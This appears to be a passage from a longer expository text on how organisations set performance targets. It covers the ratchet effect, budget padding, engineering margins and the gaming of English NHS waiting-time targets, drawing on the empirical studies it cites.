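A is the aspiration level, P is the organisation's own result, and C is the result of comparable organisations. The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

In an invented example, the new target level gives a weight of 0.6 to the old level, 0.3 to the latest result and 0.1 to peers. The old level is 100 and peers are at 110. After a result of 120, the new level is 60 + 36 + 11 = 107. After a result of 80, it is 60 + 24 + 11 = 95. In both cases, the level keeps moving even if the result and the peers then stay the same.

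| | Result of 120 every year | Result of 80 every year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 107 | 95 |
| After two years | 111.2 | 92 |
| After three years | 113.7 | 90.2 |
| In the long run | 117.5 | 87.5 |

The organisation with a result of 80 misses its level by 20 at first and by only 7.5 in the end, although its result has not improved. Without the comparison with peers, its level would fall to 80 and the organisation would count as successful. The organisation with a result of 120 starts 20 above its level and ends 2.5 above it, which gives a manager who knows the rule a reason to hold back in a good year.

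### Estimates from real targets

Theresa Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, studied groups of people who played the top managers of simulated companies. Lant compared a simple rule of adjusting to feedback with models in which the groups form expectations about the future. The feedback rule gave the most robust description of how the groups set their aspiration levels, but the groups tended to be too optimistic and did not always adjust in small steps.

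Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, studied the targets of a real company. As in Lant's simulations, a unit's new target rose with its old target and with the amount by which it had beaten that target. But a unit that was ahead of similar units got a lower target than its own record would suggest. Mezias and colleagues attributed this to managers' efforts to even out results across similar units.

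The negative sign may look like evidence against Cyert and March, whose rule gives peers a positive weight. In fact their rule predicts it. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula can also take the form

new level = A + (a₂ + a₃)(P − A) − a₃(P − C),

where all the values on the right are last year's. P − C is the organisation's lead over its peers, and its coefficient is negative. With the invented weights and a result of 120, this gives 100 + 0.4 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 107, as before. For a given result of its own, a unit gets a higher target if its peers did well, and so a lower one if it is far ahead of them.

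Luo and Shinkle estimated the weights for 388 US companies from 2006 to 2016, using the sales targets that determined executives' bonuses.

| Last year's figure | Estimated effect on the new sales target, per unit |
|---|---|
| The company's own sales | 0.844 |
| Its old target | 0.051 |
| Sales of the median company in its industry | 0.008 (not significant) |

According to these estimates, an extra $10 million of sales one year goes with an increase of about $8.4 million in the next year's target. With the invented weights, the increase would be $3 million. The companies therefore came close to copying last year's result and gave little weight to their old targets.

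These figures are less precise than they look because old targets and last year's sales have a correlation of 0.98, which makes their effects hard to separate. The result for peers also depends on which companies count as peers. The average of the top 25% or top 5% of companies in an industry had a positive effect, but the average of the top 10% had a negative one, for no obvious reason. For return on assets and earnings per share, all three reference points had significant positive effects.

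The weights also varied with conditions in a company's industry. For sales targets, companies in fast-growing industries relied more on their old targets and less on last year's sales. Companies in unstable industries did the reverse and also gave more weight to their peers. This pattern held only partly for the other two measures. A single set of weights therefore seems unlikely to fit all organisations. Bonus targets may also reflect bargaining between executives and the board, not only learning.

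### Results below and above the level

In Simon's model, an organisation searches for something better when its results fall below its aspiration level. The organisation scholar Henrich Greve tested this in 1998 on American radio stations. The further a station's audience share rose above its aspiration level, the less likely the station was to change its format. When a station's share was below that level, the size of the shortfall made less difference to its likelihood of changing format.

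Like most researchers in this field, Greve calculated the stations' aspiration levels from past results and those of peers, rather than observing the stations' own targets. Luo and Shinkle counted only eight earlier published studies that measured aspiration levels directly. A study that calculates them simultaneously tests whether organisations form their levels in the assumed way and whether they act on them.

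*Rationalizing Organizational Change* offers a rival explanation. It used simulated agents that choose what they believe is best, with no aspiration level, and concluded that several founding studies of aspiration levels may have been observing maximisers. If a new format would bring an average audience share of 5%, a station that now has 2% gains by changing and one that has 8% does not, so stations with poor results will change more often even if none of them has a target. Better evidence for an aspiration level is a bend in the relationship between results and change at the level itself, especially if the researcher knows the level from the organisation's own documents.

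Recent work has questioned whether higher aspiration levels lead to more search. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* reports laboratory experiments in which people chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Those assigned a high level stuck to familiar options more than those assigned a moderate one, and they explored more narrowly when they did explore. A manager who tightens a target to encourage new ideas could therefore get fewer of them.

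Earlier research had found that the best aspiration level for long-run performance is lower when conditions change quickly. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, show that this depends on how the organisation states the level. The best degree of ambition can differ between "sell 1,000 units", "sell more than the average competitor" and "be among the top three", even in the same market. According to *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (2025), researchers now know much about how organisations set such reference points, but less about how the reference points restrict the solutions organisations then find.

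### Safety and profit at airlines

An organisation that ranked its targets preemptively and missed two in the same year would deal with them in order of rank. Airlines can be used to test this, because replacing aircraft after an accident may improve safety but costs money. An airline that ranked safety strictly first would respond to an accident in the same way whatever its profits, while one that ranked profit first would respond less if it were unprofitable.

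Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve found neither pattern in *Safe or Profitable?* (2019). They combined fleet records from airlines worldwide with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, among airlines with better than average safety records, unprofitable ones increased their aircraft sales by 55% after an accident and profitable ones by 29%. Among airlines with worse than average records, unprofitable ones were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than profitable ones.

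Gaba and Greve argue that poor profits make managers worry that the airline will not survive, so they prioritise the goal that seems more important for survival, which for an airline is safety. A profitable airline can survive a scandal and is under less pressure to react. Unfavourable press coverage of an aircraft model had a similar effect, and again the less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell.

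On this evidence, airlines rank their goals, but the order depends on their performance. This is closer to Selten's theory, in which the most urgent goal can change as the levels change, than to a goal program with fixed ranks. An analyst could approximate this behavior with two rankings and a rule for switching between them, for example when cash reserves fall below a certain number of months' costs. The study covers only one industry, where one goal is unusually closely tied to survival, so companies weighing profit against, say, customer service may behave differently.

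Selling aircraft is also only one part of safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most frequent when airlines were just meeting their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well below or well above them (Dawn, 2015). This fits poorly with the good evidence, cited in INSEAD Knowledge's article, that safety declines when profits are low. Madsen suggests that managers may unconsciously pay less attention to safety when profits are near the target. They may also cut safety spending deliberately, because an airline slightly short of its target can reach it by saving a little on maintenance or training, while one far below or far above it has much less to gain.

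## Bargaining over targets: padding, hidden capacity and the ratchet effect

People who have to meet a target usually know more about what they can achieve than the people who set it, and may have good reasons to withhold what they know. Goal programming software can't detect when they do. Suppose the workshop's production manager reports 95 machine hours when there are really 100. With emissions ranked first and profit second, the software will return a plan of 25 and 70 units, with a profit of 215 and 70 deliveries, and label it optimal. With the true figure, profit would be 5 higher and the workshop could make ten more deliveries. Underreporting leaves the production manager five spare hours to cover a breakdown or beat the target.

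### Soviet factories

Planners in the Soviet Union gave each factory an output target and tied its bonus to meeting or beating it. The economist Martin Weitzman describes two problems with this in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). First, before production started, a manager could get an easier target by convincing the planners that capacity was low. Second, planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, a practice known as the ratchet principle, so a factory that could easily beat its target had a reason to hold back during production. If the target was far too high, the factory had a reason to fail badly so that the next year's target would start from a lower figure.

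In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus scheme aimed mainly at the first problem. (For its history, Weitzman recommends a survey by Joseph Berliner, another economist.) The scheme had three stages, shown here with invented figures:

1. The planners set a tentative target of 100 units and a bonus fund of 1,000 for meeting it.
2. The factory announces its own target. The fund rises by 10 for each unit above 100 and falls by 10 for each unit below.
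3. After production, the factory gains 7 for each unit above the target it announced, or loses 13 for each unit below.

A factory that knows it can make 120 units does best by saying so.

| Announced target | Planned fund | Adjustment after production | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
| 110 | 1,100 | +70 | 1,170 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 130 | 1,300 | −130 | 1,170 |

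If the factory is unsure of its output, announcing one more unit gains it 3 when it reaches the higher target and costs it 3 when it doesn't. It therefore announces the level it has a 50% chance of reaching. In general, if the three rates are β for the announcement, α for extra output and γ for a shortfall, with α < β < γ, the factory picks a target it will reach with probability

(γ − β)/(γ − α).

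Planners who want safer promises can raise the penalty. With γ = 19 instead of 13, the probability becomes 75%.

Weitzman thought the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice, and mentioned reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it. The scheme also leaves room to bargain over the tentative target. A factory that talks this target down from 100 to 80 still collects an extra 200, whatever it announces afterwards. The planners intended to fix all these figures for five years at a time, which would reduce the incentive to hold back but not remove it.

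### How much of the bonus the ratchet takes back

The ratchet effect is the loss of effort that follows when good results today lead to harder targets tomorrow. Weitzman modelled it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a simple version, a factory earns b for each unit above its target and loses b for each unit below. Next year's target equals this year's plus a share λ of the excess. The factory discounts future earnings at the interest rate r.

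Suppose the factory makes one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output. It earns b now, but next year's target is λ higher, which costs it λb. That year's output falls short of the raised target, so the target drops back by a share λ of the gap and is λ(1 − λ) too high the year after, then λ(1 − λ)², and so on. In today's money, the later losses add up to

λb/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)b/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²b/(1 + r)³ + …

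Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 + r), so the sum is λb/(r + λ). Taking this from b leaves

b × r/(r + λ).

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the factory keeps a sixth of b. If b is $60, the account looks like this.

| Year | Increase in target | Change in bonus | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | none | +$60 | +$60.00 |
| Next year | 0.5 | −$30 | −$27.27 |
| Second year | 0.25 | −$15 | −$12.40 |
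| Third year | 0.125 | −$7.50 | −$5.63 |
| All later years | shrinking | −$7.50 in total | −$4.70 |
| Total | | | +$10.00 |

A factory that permanently raises its output by one unit does no better per unit. It earns $60 in the first year, $30 in the second, $15 in the third and so on as the target catches up. Together, these payments are worth the same as $10 a year forever.

The extra unit is therefore worth making only if it costs the factory less than $10 in effort. Planners who knew r and λ could restore the full incentive by paying $360 a unit, but a bad year would then cost the factory six times as much. Adjusting the target more slowly also helps: with λ = 0.1, the factory keeps half of b. A manager who expects to change jobs next year keeps all of b.

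The model assumes that planners follow a known rule, but they may promise to ignore a good year and then find the new information too useful to pass up. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, showed that the effect also arises when planners can't commit to a rule. However, *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (1987) found that managers who receive a fixed bonus for reaching the target, plus a reward for beating it, produce below capacity only under certain conditions.

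### Targets that rise more easily than they fall

In Weitzman's model, targets fall after a bad year as readily as they rise after a good one. But firms commonly raise targets when managers beat them and lower them less, or not at all, when managers miss them. *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues, 2012) summarises the earlier evidence for this, including Leone and Rock's *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting* (2002).

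A lucky year is much more costly if targets never come down. In the example, one extra unit of output raises the target by half a unit for good. The factory gains $60 once and then loses $30 every year. Those losses have a present value of $300, so it ends up $240 worse off. A permanent improvement still pays, because output keeps up with the target, so managers under such a rule should be keenest to hide gains they don't expect to last.

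Store managers seem to behave roughly this way. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, studied retail managers whose sales targets depended on the previous year's sales. Those who were ahead after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, and those who slowed down were more likely to beat the next year's target. The slowdown alone would be weak evidence of a ratchet effect, because a manager who has already secured this year's bonus has less reason to push. Their greater success the following year fits the ratchet effect better, though managers may benefit from an easier target without having planned it.

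### How much output is lost

The best measurement of the loss comes from *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025), a study of salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks producer. About 65% of their pay depended on performance, and most of that on sales relative to a monthly goal. In about half the sales force, supervisors set the goals as they saw fit. On average, a salesperson who beat a goal by 10% faced a goal about 6% higher the next month, but some supervisors hardly reacted to good results and others raised goals by almost the whole excess.

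In August 2016 the company moved all these salespeople to a single formula. Each goal became the sum of 25% of the previous month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. Sales rose most among the people whose supervisors had ratcheted hardest, as would be expected if ratcheting had been holding sales down. A difference of one standard deviation in the old supervisor's ratcheting was associated with an average sales increase of 19%.

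Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing ratcheting would raise sales by 34% to 39%. They call this an upper bound, because no firm can credibly promise never to look at past sales. They also found that introducing some ratcheting where there was none reduced sales by twice as much as increasing it from average to high levels.

The size of these figures is uncertain. Before the change, people under harsher supervisors sold less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The new formula is also a ratchet. Its weights add up to 100%, so each extra sale raises later goals by one sale in total. If the commission were linear and the interest rate were 10% a year, a salesperson would keep only about 5% of the reward for a one-off extra sale. But half of the increase in goals comes a year later, and the study's measure of ratcheting covers only the reaction to last month's sales.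 Salespeople who responded to the change may have been thinking mainly about next month.

An earlier experiment at the same company adds support for the basic mechanism. In 2013, two of the three researchers raised goals in one product category and lowered them in another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more in the category with the lower goal, where effort now paid better, while those whose supervisors ratcheted strongly did the opposite. In a 2017 union document, one salesperson said, "I just meet the goals."

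In two large field experiments, warehouse workers hardly slowed down when the firm used their current speed to set their future target rates (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*). The paper's model predicted that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5%. The 1,294 new recruits in the first experiment slowed down by 0.1%, which was not significant, and the 1,447 workers in the second by 1.0% over ten months. The workers did respond to pay, since effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added incentive pay to hourly wages.

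Most of the workers apparently hadn't realized that working fast would hurt them later. In an online version of the task, only 19% of participants mentioned this when asked for the best strategy under the complicated scheme, compared with 44% under a simplified one. Workers under the simple scheme also slowed down by nearly as much as the model predicted. Complexity therefore protected the firm from this slowdown, though the firm would be uncomfortable relying on it.

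The Chilean salespeople had had years to learn how their supervisors set goals, but their employer's dominance of its industry may have mattered as much. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which substantial ratchet effects almost disappeared once there was competition in the labour market. If workers who show high ability can move to another employer, their current one can't easily demand more for the same pay.

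### Firms that spare their good performers

A firm can also avoid the ratchet effect by raising targets less than a good year's results would justify. Indjejikian and colleagues surveyed 666 companies and business units in mid-2009. Well-performing firms commonly lowered the earnings target after executives missed it but rarely raised it after they beat it. Poorly performing firms commonly raised the target after executives beat it but rarely lowered it after they missed it. Executives who had beaten their 2008 target were 22% more likely to meet the 2009 one than those who had missed it.

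In effect, such firms let successful managers keep their easy targets. Unlike the managers in Weitzman's factory, these managers can expect to keep the benefit of a good year, so they have no reason to hide it.

The survey's timing is a drawback, because even a generous board has few good results to respond to in a deep recession. But *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using nine annual surveys from the calmer years of 2011 to 2019. Firms raised targets after good performance, yet managers rated the new targets as easier to reach. If a division could make 100 units last year and can make 115 this year, raising its target from 100 to 107 looks like a ratchet, but the division now has eight units to spare where it had none. The study therefore argues that researchers should look at changes in difficulty, and that older tests can mislead.

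The managers supplied the difficulty ratings themselves, and success may have made them more confident. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence if the ratchet effect depends on the relationship between the two sides. An executive can reach a long-term understanding about targets with a board more easily than a salesperson can with a supervisor who may change within the year.

Another way to weaken the ratchet is to set targets partly by the results of similar units, so that one unit's extra sales have less effect on its own target. IESE Business School describes a five-year study of 376 branches of a travel company, in which comparison with similar branches helped managers judge whether a good year reflected a lasting trend. The branches could defeat this by all holding back, but they would have to agree to do so. Bojilov and colleagues report that when the output of laboratory groups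 was counted collectively, members restricted it only if they could talk to each other.

### Jensen's case against paying for budgets

In most companies, managers can ask for an easier target, which is faster and less expensive than holding back output to get one. Budget padding means understating expected revenue or overstating expected costs to get a budget that is easy to meet. Jensen (2003) argued in *Paying People to Lie* that companies cause padding by tying bonuses to the budget.

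In a typical bonus plan, the bonus starts at about 80% of the budgeted result and stops rising at about 120%. A manager who expects a profit of $10 million would much rather have a budget of $8 million than $12 million. Senior managers know this and demand more than they think possible. Neither side ends up giving an honest estimate, so the company has no reliable figures for planning.

Jensen describes a company whose budget round ran from May to November. Division heads tried to submit forecasts that were easy to achieve but not so low that they infuriated the chief executive, and the better negotiators got smaller increases in their targets. For five years, one division cited the cost of re-engineering a product as a reason for a lower target, though the company kept rejecting the project. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the project would have prevented.

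He proposes paying managers along a straight line that does not depend on the budget. If the bonus is 1% of profit, a profit of $10 million earns the manager $100,000 whether the budget was $8 million or $12 million. Managers then have no financial reason to misstate what they expect, and the company can still use budgets for planning.

However, the bonus line has to stay fixed. Weitzman's factory also had a straight line, b for every unit, but it still lost most of the reward to the ratchet because the line moved with past output. Jensen warns that companies like to use this year's result as the base for next year's bonus, which brings the gaming back. He suggests fixing the bonus lines several years ahead, using long-term forecasts, but admits that no solution is perfect. If the market grows faster than expected, the company will overpay and be tempted to break its word.

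A plan in which pay rises in a straight line with profit should also charge managers for losses, but few people would accept a job in which they might owe their employer money. If the company sets a minimum for pay, the line bends at that point, and a manager near the bend again has a reason to manipulate the figures.

Psychologists who study goals object that Jensen gives up something valuable. He quotes a review by Edwin Locke, who counted more than 500 studies, about 90% of them with positive results, and reported an average improvement of 16% in real organisations. Jensen replies that these studies rarely measure the harm done by gaming, particularly in laboratories, where people have little time to learn how to game a target. More recent field evidence supports Locke's side. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* used unusual weather, which made some store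 employees' monthly targets harder or easier by chance, and found that challenging but achievable targets raised daily sales. Using weather separates the effect of target difficulty from any bargaining, but it also means the result can't show what happens when employees help to set the target.

Weitzman had already raised a different objection in 1976, when he considered abolishing targets. If factories depend on each other's output, planners need to know in advance who will produce what. A shortage of a part can be disastrous, and an unexpected surplus is nearly worthless. Straight-line pay removes the reason to lie about a forecast, but it doesn't reward the effort of making an accurate one. In Jensen's own example, a regional sales head at a beverage company deliberately forecast too little demand, the operations staff believed the forecast, and the region ran out of its main product over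 a holiday. Under the Soviet scheme, an accurate forecast would have earned the sales head more. But that scheme needs a bend in the pay line at the announced target, which Jensen wants to remove. A company therefore has to decide whether accurate forecasts are worth some manipulation around them.

A company's potential gain from Jensen's remedy is very uncertain. He suggests productivity increases of 50% to 100% in the places affected, relying mainly on records that the sociologist Donald Roy kept in a single machine shop and published in 1952. The Chilean study's upper bound is lower than that, and the warehouse experiments suggest that some firms would gain almost nothing.

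### Margins and requirements in engineering

Engineers also pad their figures, even when no bonus is at stake. Suppose a rocket can lift a spacecraft of 1,200 kg. The lead engineers hold back 200 kg as a margin in case parts turn out heavier than expected, and divide the other 1,000 kg among ten subsystem teams, such as power and communications. Each team's share becomes a requirement, the most its subsystem may weigh. As the design becomes firmer, the lead engineers release some of the margin to teams that need it.

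Each team knows its own part best. If it asks for too small a weight allowance, it may face months of redesign, and if it finishes with weight to spare, the lead engineers may give the surplus to another team. Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang (2015), in *Biased Information Passing Between Subsystems Over Time in Complex System Design*, interviewed twelve practitioners at a large aerospace organisation. Subsystem engineers often gave other teams worst-case figures when negotiating trade-offs, to protect themselves against later needs, a practice they called adding margin. In the researchers' simulations, padded figures led to more rounds of design and worse final designs. Twelve interviews at one organisation can show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or how much engineers pad.

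Separate margins waste a lot of weight even if every team is honest about its uncertainty. Suppose each of the ten parts will weigh 100 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A team that wants to be about 98% sure of meeting its limit will ask for 120 kg, so the ten requests use up all 1,200 kg. But heavy and light parts partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only √10 × 10, or about 32 kg. A shared reserve of 63 kg would give the same confidence of meeting the limit for the whole spacecraft. If the lead engineers don't know that the requests already contain a margin, they may add another 20% and conclude that they need a rocket that can lift 1,440 kg.

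The shared reserve is less effective if the teams' errors go in the same direction, for example because every team relied on the same optimistic figure for cabling. It also requires teams to report what they honestly expect and trust the lead engineers' promise to help later, and the ratchet effect undermines promises like that.

People who write requirements inflate them too. Coman and Ronen describe how requirements for new products grow because people want to leave all options open and tacitly understand that some will be downgraded later. Developers who know this can't tell which requirements the customer really needs.

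In 2007 the engineer Paul Collopy made a more basic objection, which holds even if everyone reports honest figures. He argued that many fixed requirements make a complex design worse, because a team has no reason to do better than its limit. Suppose two parts have a limit of 50 kg each, and saving a kilogram costs one team $1,000 and the other $10,000. If the first part weighed 45 kg and the second 55 kg, the total weight would be the same and the project would save $45,000. Neither team will propose this, since both already meet their requirements. With hundreds of parts and separate limits on weight, cost and power, a project can miss many such exchanges.

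The alternative is to give every team a price for each kilogram and each watt and ask it to maximise the total value of its part. In goal programming terms, this replaces a long list of hard constraints with weights. In *Changing Subsystem Information Strategies Using Weighted Objectives*, Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang (2019) also used weighted objectives to make designs more robust to padded information.

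But teams can't work in parallel without some fixed figures. The people who design a bracket need to know how heavy the camera will be, just as Weitzman's planners needed to know how many parts would arrive. A buyer can also weigh a finished part and refuse it if it exceeds 50 kg, whereas checking that a supplier made the best trade-off would require most of the supplier's knowledge. Someone would also have to work out the prices, and a kilogram is worth far more when the spacecraft is close to the rocket's limit than when it is well below it. Teams that now exaggerate their weight could still mislead under the new system by exaggerating the cost of reducing it.

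These replies justify requirements where parts have to fit together, a contract needs a test, or the limit is physical or legal, but they don't justify a separate fixed limit on every quantity for every component. For weight, a project could keep the rocket's limit as a hard constraint, hold one shared reserve, and let teams trade kilograms at a stated price until the design is final.

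## What people do when a fixed target decides their reward

Suppose the workshop's production manager will get a bonus for 90 deliveries this month and is on course for 84. The manager might find a faster way to set up the machines and deliver 95. The manager could also get the monthly report to show 90 in any of three ways: paying for overtime until the total reaches 90 and then sending everyone home, skipping the quality checks because the bonus doesn't depend on them, or entering six unfinished units as delivered.

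Under a bonus like this, as in Simon's two-valued payoff, 89 deliveries earn no more than 40. The ninetieth delivery earns the whole bonus, and further deliveries add nothing to it.

### What each response looks like in the data

A manager rewarded for meeting a fixed target has four options: make real improvements, stop trying once the target is met, neglect whatever has no target, or report false results. These tend to leave different patterns in the data.

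| Response | Targeted results | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | better well away from the target as well as near it | independent measures improve too |
| Effort that stops at the line | many just good enough, few just short, little change elsewhere | independent records agree with the reported figures |
| Neglect | better | results without a target get worse |
| False reporting | many just good enough, few just short | independent records disagree with the reported figures |

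A cluster of results that only just meet a target can come from either honest effort or false reporting. Suppose an ambulance service has an eight-minute response target and would normally reach 100 patients in seven to eight minutes and another 100 in eight to nine. The counts become 140 and 60 whether crews hurry to reach 40 of the slower group just within the target or a clerk changes 40 of the recorded times to match.

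Marathon runners produce such clusters without any cheating. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2017) examined 9,789,093 finishing times and found significant clusters at round numbers such as four hours. Runners don't record their own times, and for most of them finishing in 3:59 instead of 4:01 makes no practical difference. The clusters came from planning and from changes of effort near the finish line. Allen and colleagues ruled out other explanations, namely qualifying times for other races, the influence of other runners and official pacesetters. They reproduced the basic shape of the distribution with a simple model in which people mind falling short of a reference point more than they enjoy beating it.

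A sharp peak in results near a target is more suspicious when people have less control over the result. A runner can sprint at the end, and a doctor can decide to admit a patient after three hours and 50 minutes. An ambulance crew several kilometres away has much less control over whether it arrives just before or just after eight minutes.

### Star ratings in English health care

In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for the National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run England's hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings depended on about 50 kinds of target, including a small set of key ones. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared its reported successes with the evidence of gaming.

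| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | the worst ambulance trusts went from about 40% in 1999–2000 to nearly 70% in 2002–03 | a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to under 8 minutes |
| Deal with emergency patients within 4 hours | the share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | some hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while performance was under measurement |
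| No wait of over 12 months for planned admission | almost nobody waited that long by March 2003 | 3 of 41 trusts had deliberately misreported waiting lists |

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only when it became a key target for the star ratings. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no comparable system of ratings and sanctions, and their long waits for planned admission did not generally improve. In March 2003, 10% of patients on Scottish waiting lists had waited over a year, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The ratings and sanctions therefore clearly changed the reported figures, but Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of the change was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

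The ambulance records contain the clearest sign of false reporting. Normally, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer. In the suspect trusts, the number peaked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. Trusts also differed in what they called a life-threatening emergency. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%, so two trusts that reached the same percentage of calls on time could be measuring very different groups of patients.

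Ambulance trusts also tended to reach 75% without going much beyond it. Critics alleged that some had moved their depots from the countryside into towns, which would let them reach more patients within eight minutes but make rural patients wait longer.

The worst documented harm came from neglecting work that had no target. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher. In goal programming terms, the hospital acted as if new appointments had top priority and follow-ups were not in the model.

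Some tactics kept the records accurate under the rules but made them misleading, so an auditor who checked only the recorded times would have found nothing wrong. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside the emergency department until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. Patients also had to have a bed within 12 hours, so one hospital put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

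Patient surveys offer a partial check on the emergency figures. Officially, 96% of patients were dealt with in under four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been. Patients may misremember or start counting at a different moment, but 19 points is a large gap. Still, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, and patients had no stake in the ratings, so some of the improvement seems to have been real.

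### Fewer deaths under the four-hour limit

The best evidence on the emergency target comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), which analyses 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments from April 2011 to March 2013. By then hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed this level in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140.

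The number of patients leaving the department rose to a very large peak just before the four-hour target. A major American hospital without the target had no such peak. Falsified times explain little of this peak. Accurately recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and departures from that pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Many hospitals also missed the target by a small margin and paid the fines, which makes little sense if they could have falsified a few more records instead.

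To estimate waiting times without the limit, Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the times they assumed the limit didn't affect, those under 180 minutes and over 400. They then compared the curve with the actual times in between to estimate how many patients had left earlier because of the limit. Affected patients spent an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, less in the department. Those who left before the limit instead of after it spent 59 minutes less.

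A simple comparison of death rates before and after four hours would have been misleading, because patients with long waits tend to have more complicated conditions. Moving some of them to the earlier side of the limit changes the mix of patients there. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that the new mix alone would produce. With invented figures, suppose 80% of the patients on the early side would have left by then anyway and have a death rate of 2%, while the other 20% moved there because of the limit and have a death rate of 3% without it. The expected rate is

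0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%.

An observed rate of 1.9% would then be about 14% lower than expected, which matches the reduction found in deaths within 30 days. After a year the reduction was only 3%, mainly because more patients in the whole group had died by then. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost was £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained, in line with what the NHS routinely pays for treatments.

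The limit also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, but the additional admissions used few hospital resources on the ward. Many of these patients seem to have been admitted to meet the time limit. Government payments for hospital stays rose by about 5%.

Shorter waits are a better explanation for the lives saved than these additional admissions, though both are possible. The limit's effects on waits and on deaths both differed between patients with more and less severe conditions. The number of additional admissions it caused varied with how full the wards were, but its effects on waits and deaths hardly changed. Most of the reduction in deaths was among patients with conditions for which rapid treatment is known to help.

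The calculation depends on the assumption that the patients who moved across the limit were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer. If doctors had hurried the healthier ones through, the expected death rate would be too high and the limit would appear to save more lives than it did. Gruber and colleagues tested for this using characteristics such as age and found little sign of it, though doctors can see things about a patient that databases don't record. The estimate also covers only the limit's short-term effect, with staff and computer systems held constant, so it excludes lives saved or lost because hospitals reorganised around the target.

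Evidence from other countries is encouraging but less certain. The Health Research Council of New Zealand reports that researchers linked a six-hour limit there to hundreds fewer deaths. A four-hour rule in Australia reduced crowding, but Open Forum reports that its effect on deaths within 30 days remained unclear.

### The four-hour target in 2025 and 2026

The official English target is still 95%, but hospitals haven't met it for more than a decade. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that the national figure fell from 95.7% in 2013–14 to a low of 70.8% in 2022–23, then rose to 74.9% in 2025–26. Since 2023, NHS England, which oversees the service, has set lower interim targets, including 78% for March 2026, when hospitals reached 77.1%. It now aims for an annual average of 85% by 2028–29. The planning framework described in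 the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026) includes an intermediate objective of 82%.

The national figure combines major emergency departments, which dealt with 60.9% of patients in time in 2025–26, with specialist and minor injury units, which managed about 96% or more. An extra million visits to minor injury units, with 97% dealt with in time, would raise the national figure by about three-quarters of a point without shortening anyone's wait. Treating minor injuries elsewhere can be good policy, but it raises the combined figure whether or not it helps the major departments.

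A patient who has already waited more than four hours can't count as a success, so a hospital judged only on this target gains nothing by hurrying. The share of patients who waited at least 12 hours rose from around 3% before the COVID-19 pandemic to around 10% in 2025–26. One would expect this pattern if hospitals neglected patients who had missed the target, but a strong rival explanation is that many departments had nowhere to send people. Hospital beds were 92% full on average, and in April 2026 patients well enough to leave accounted for nearly 15% of the days that beds were in use.

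Emergency doctors have defended the target but objected to how NHS England rewards it. Their professional body, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2019), argued that the target protected all patients and that departments had been badly short of resources before it was introduced. When NHS England offered hospitals money to reach the interim level of 76%, the College said in *A&E performance improvements "difficult to celebrate"* that it feared hospitals would concentrate on "quick wins" while patients with complex problems waited longer.

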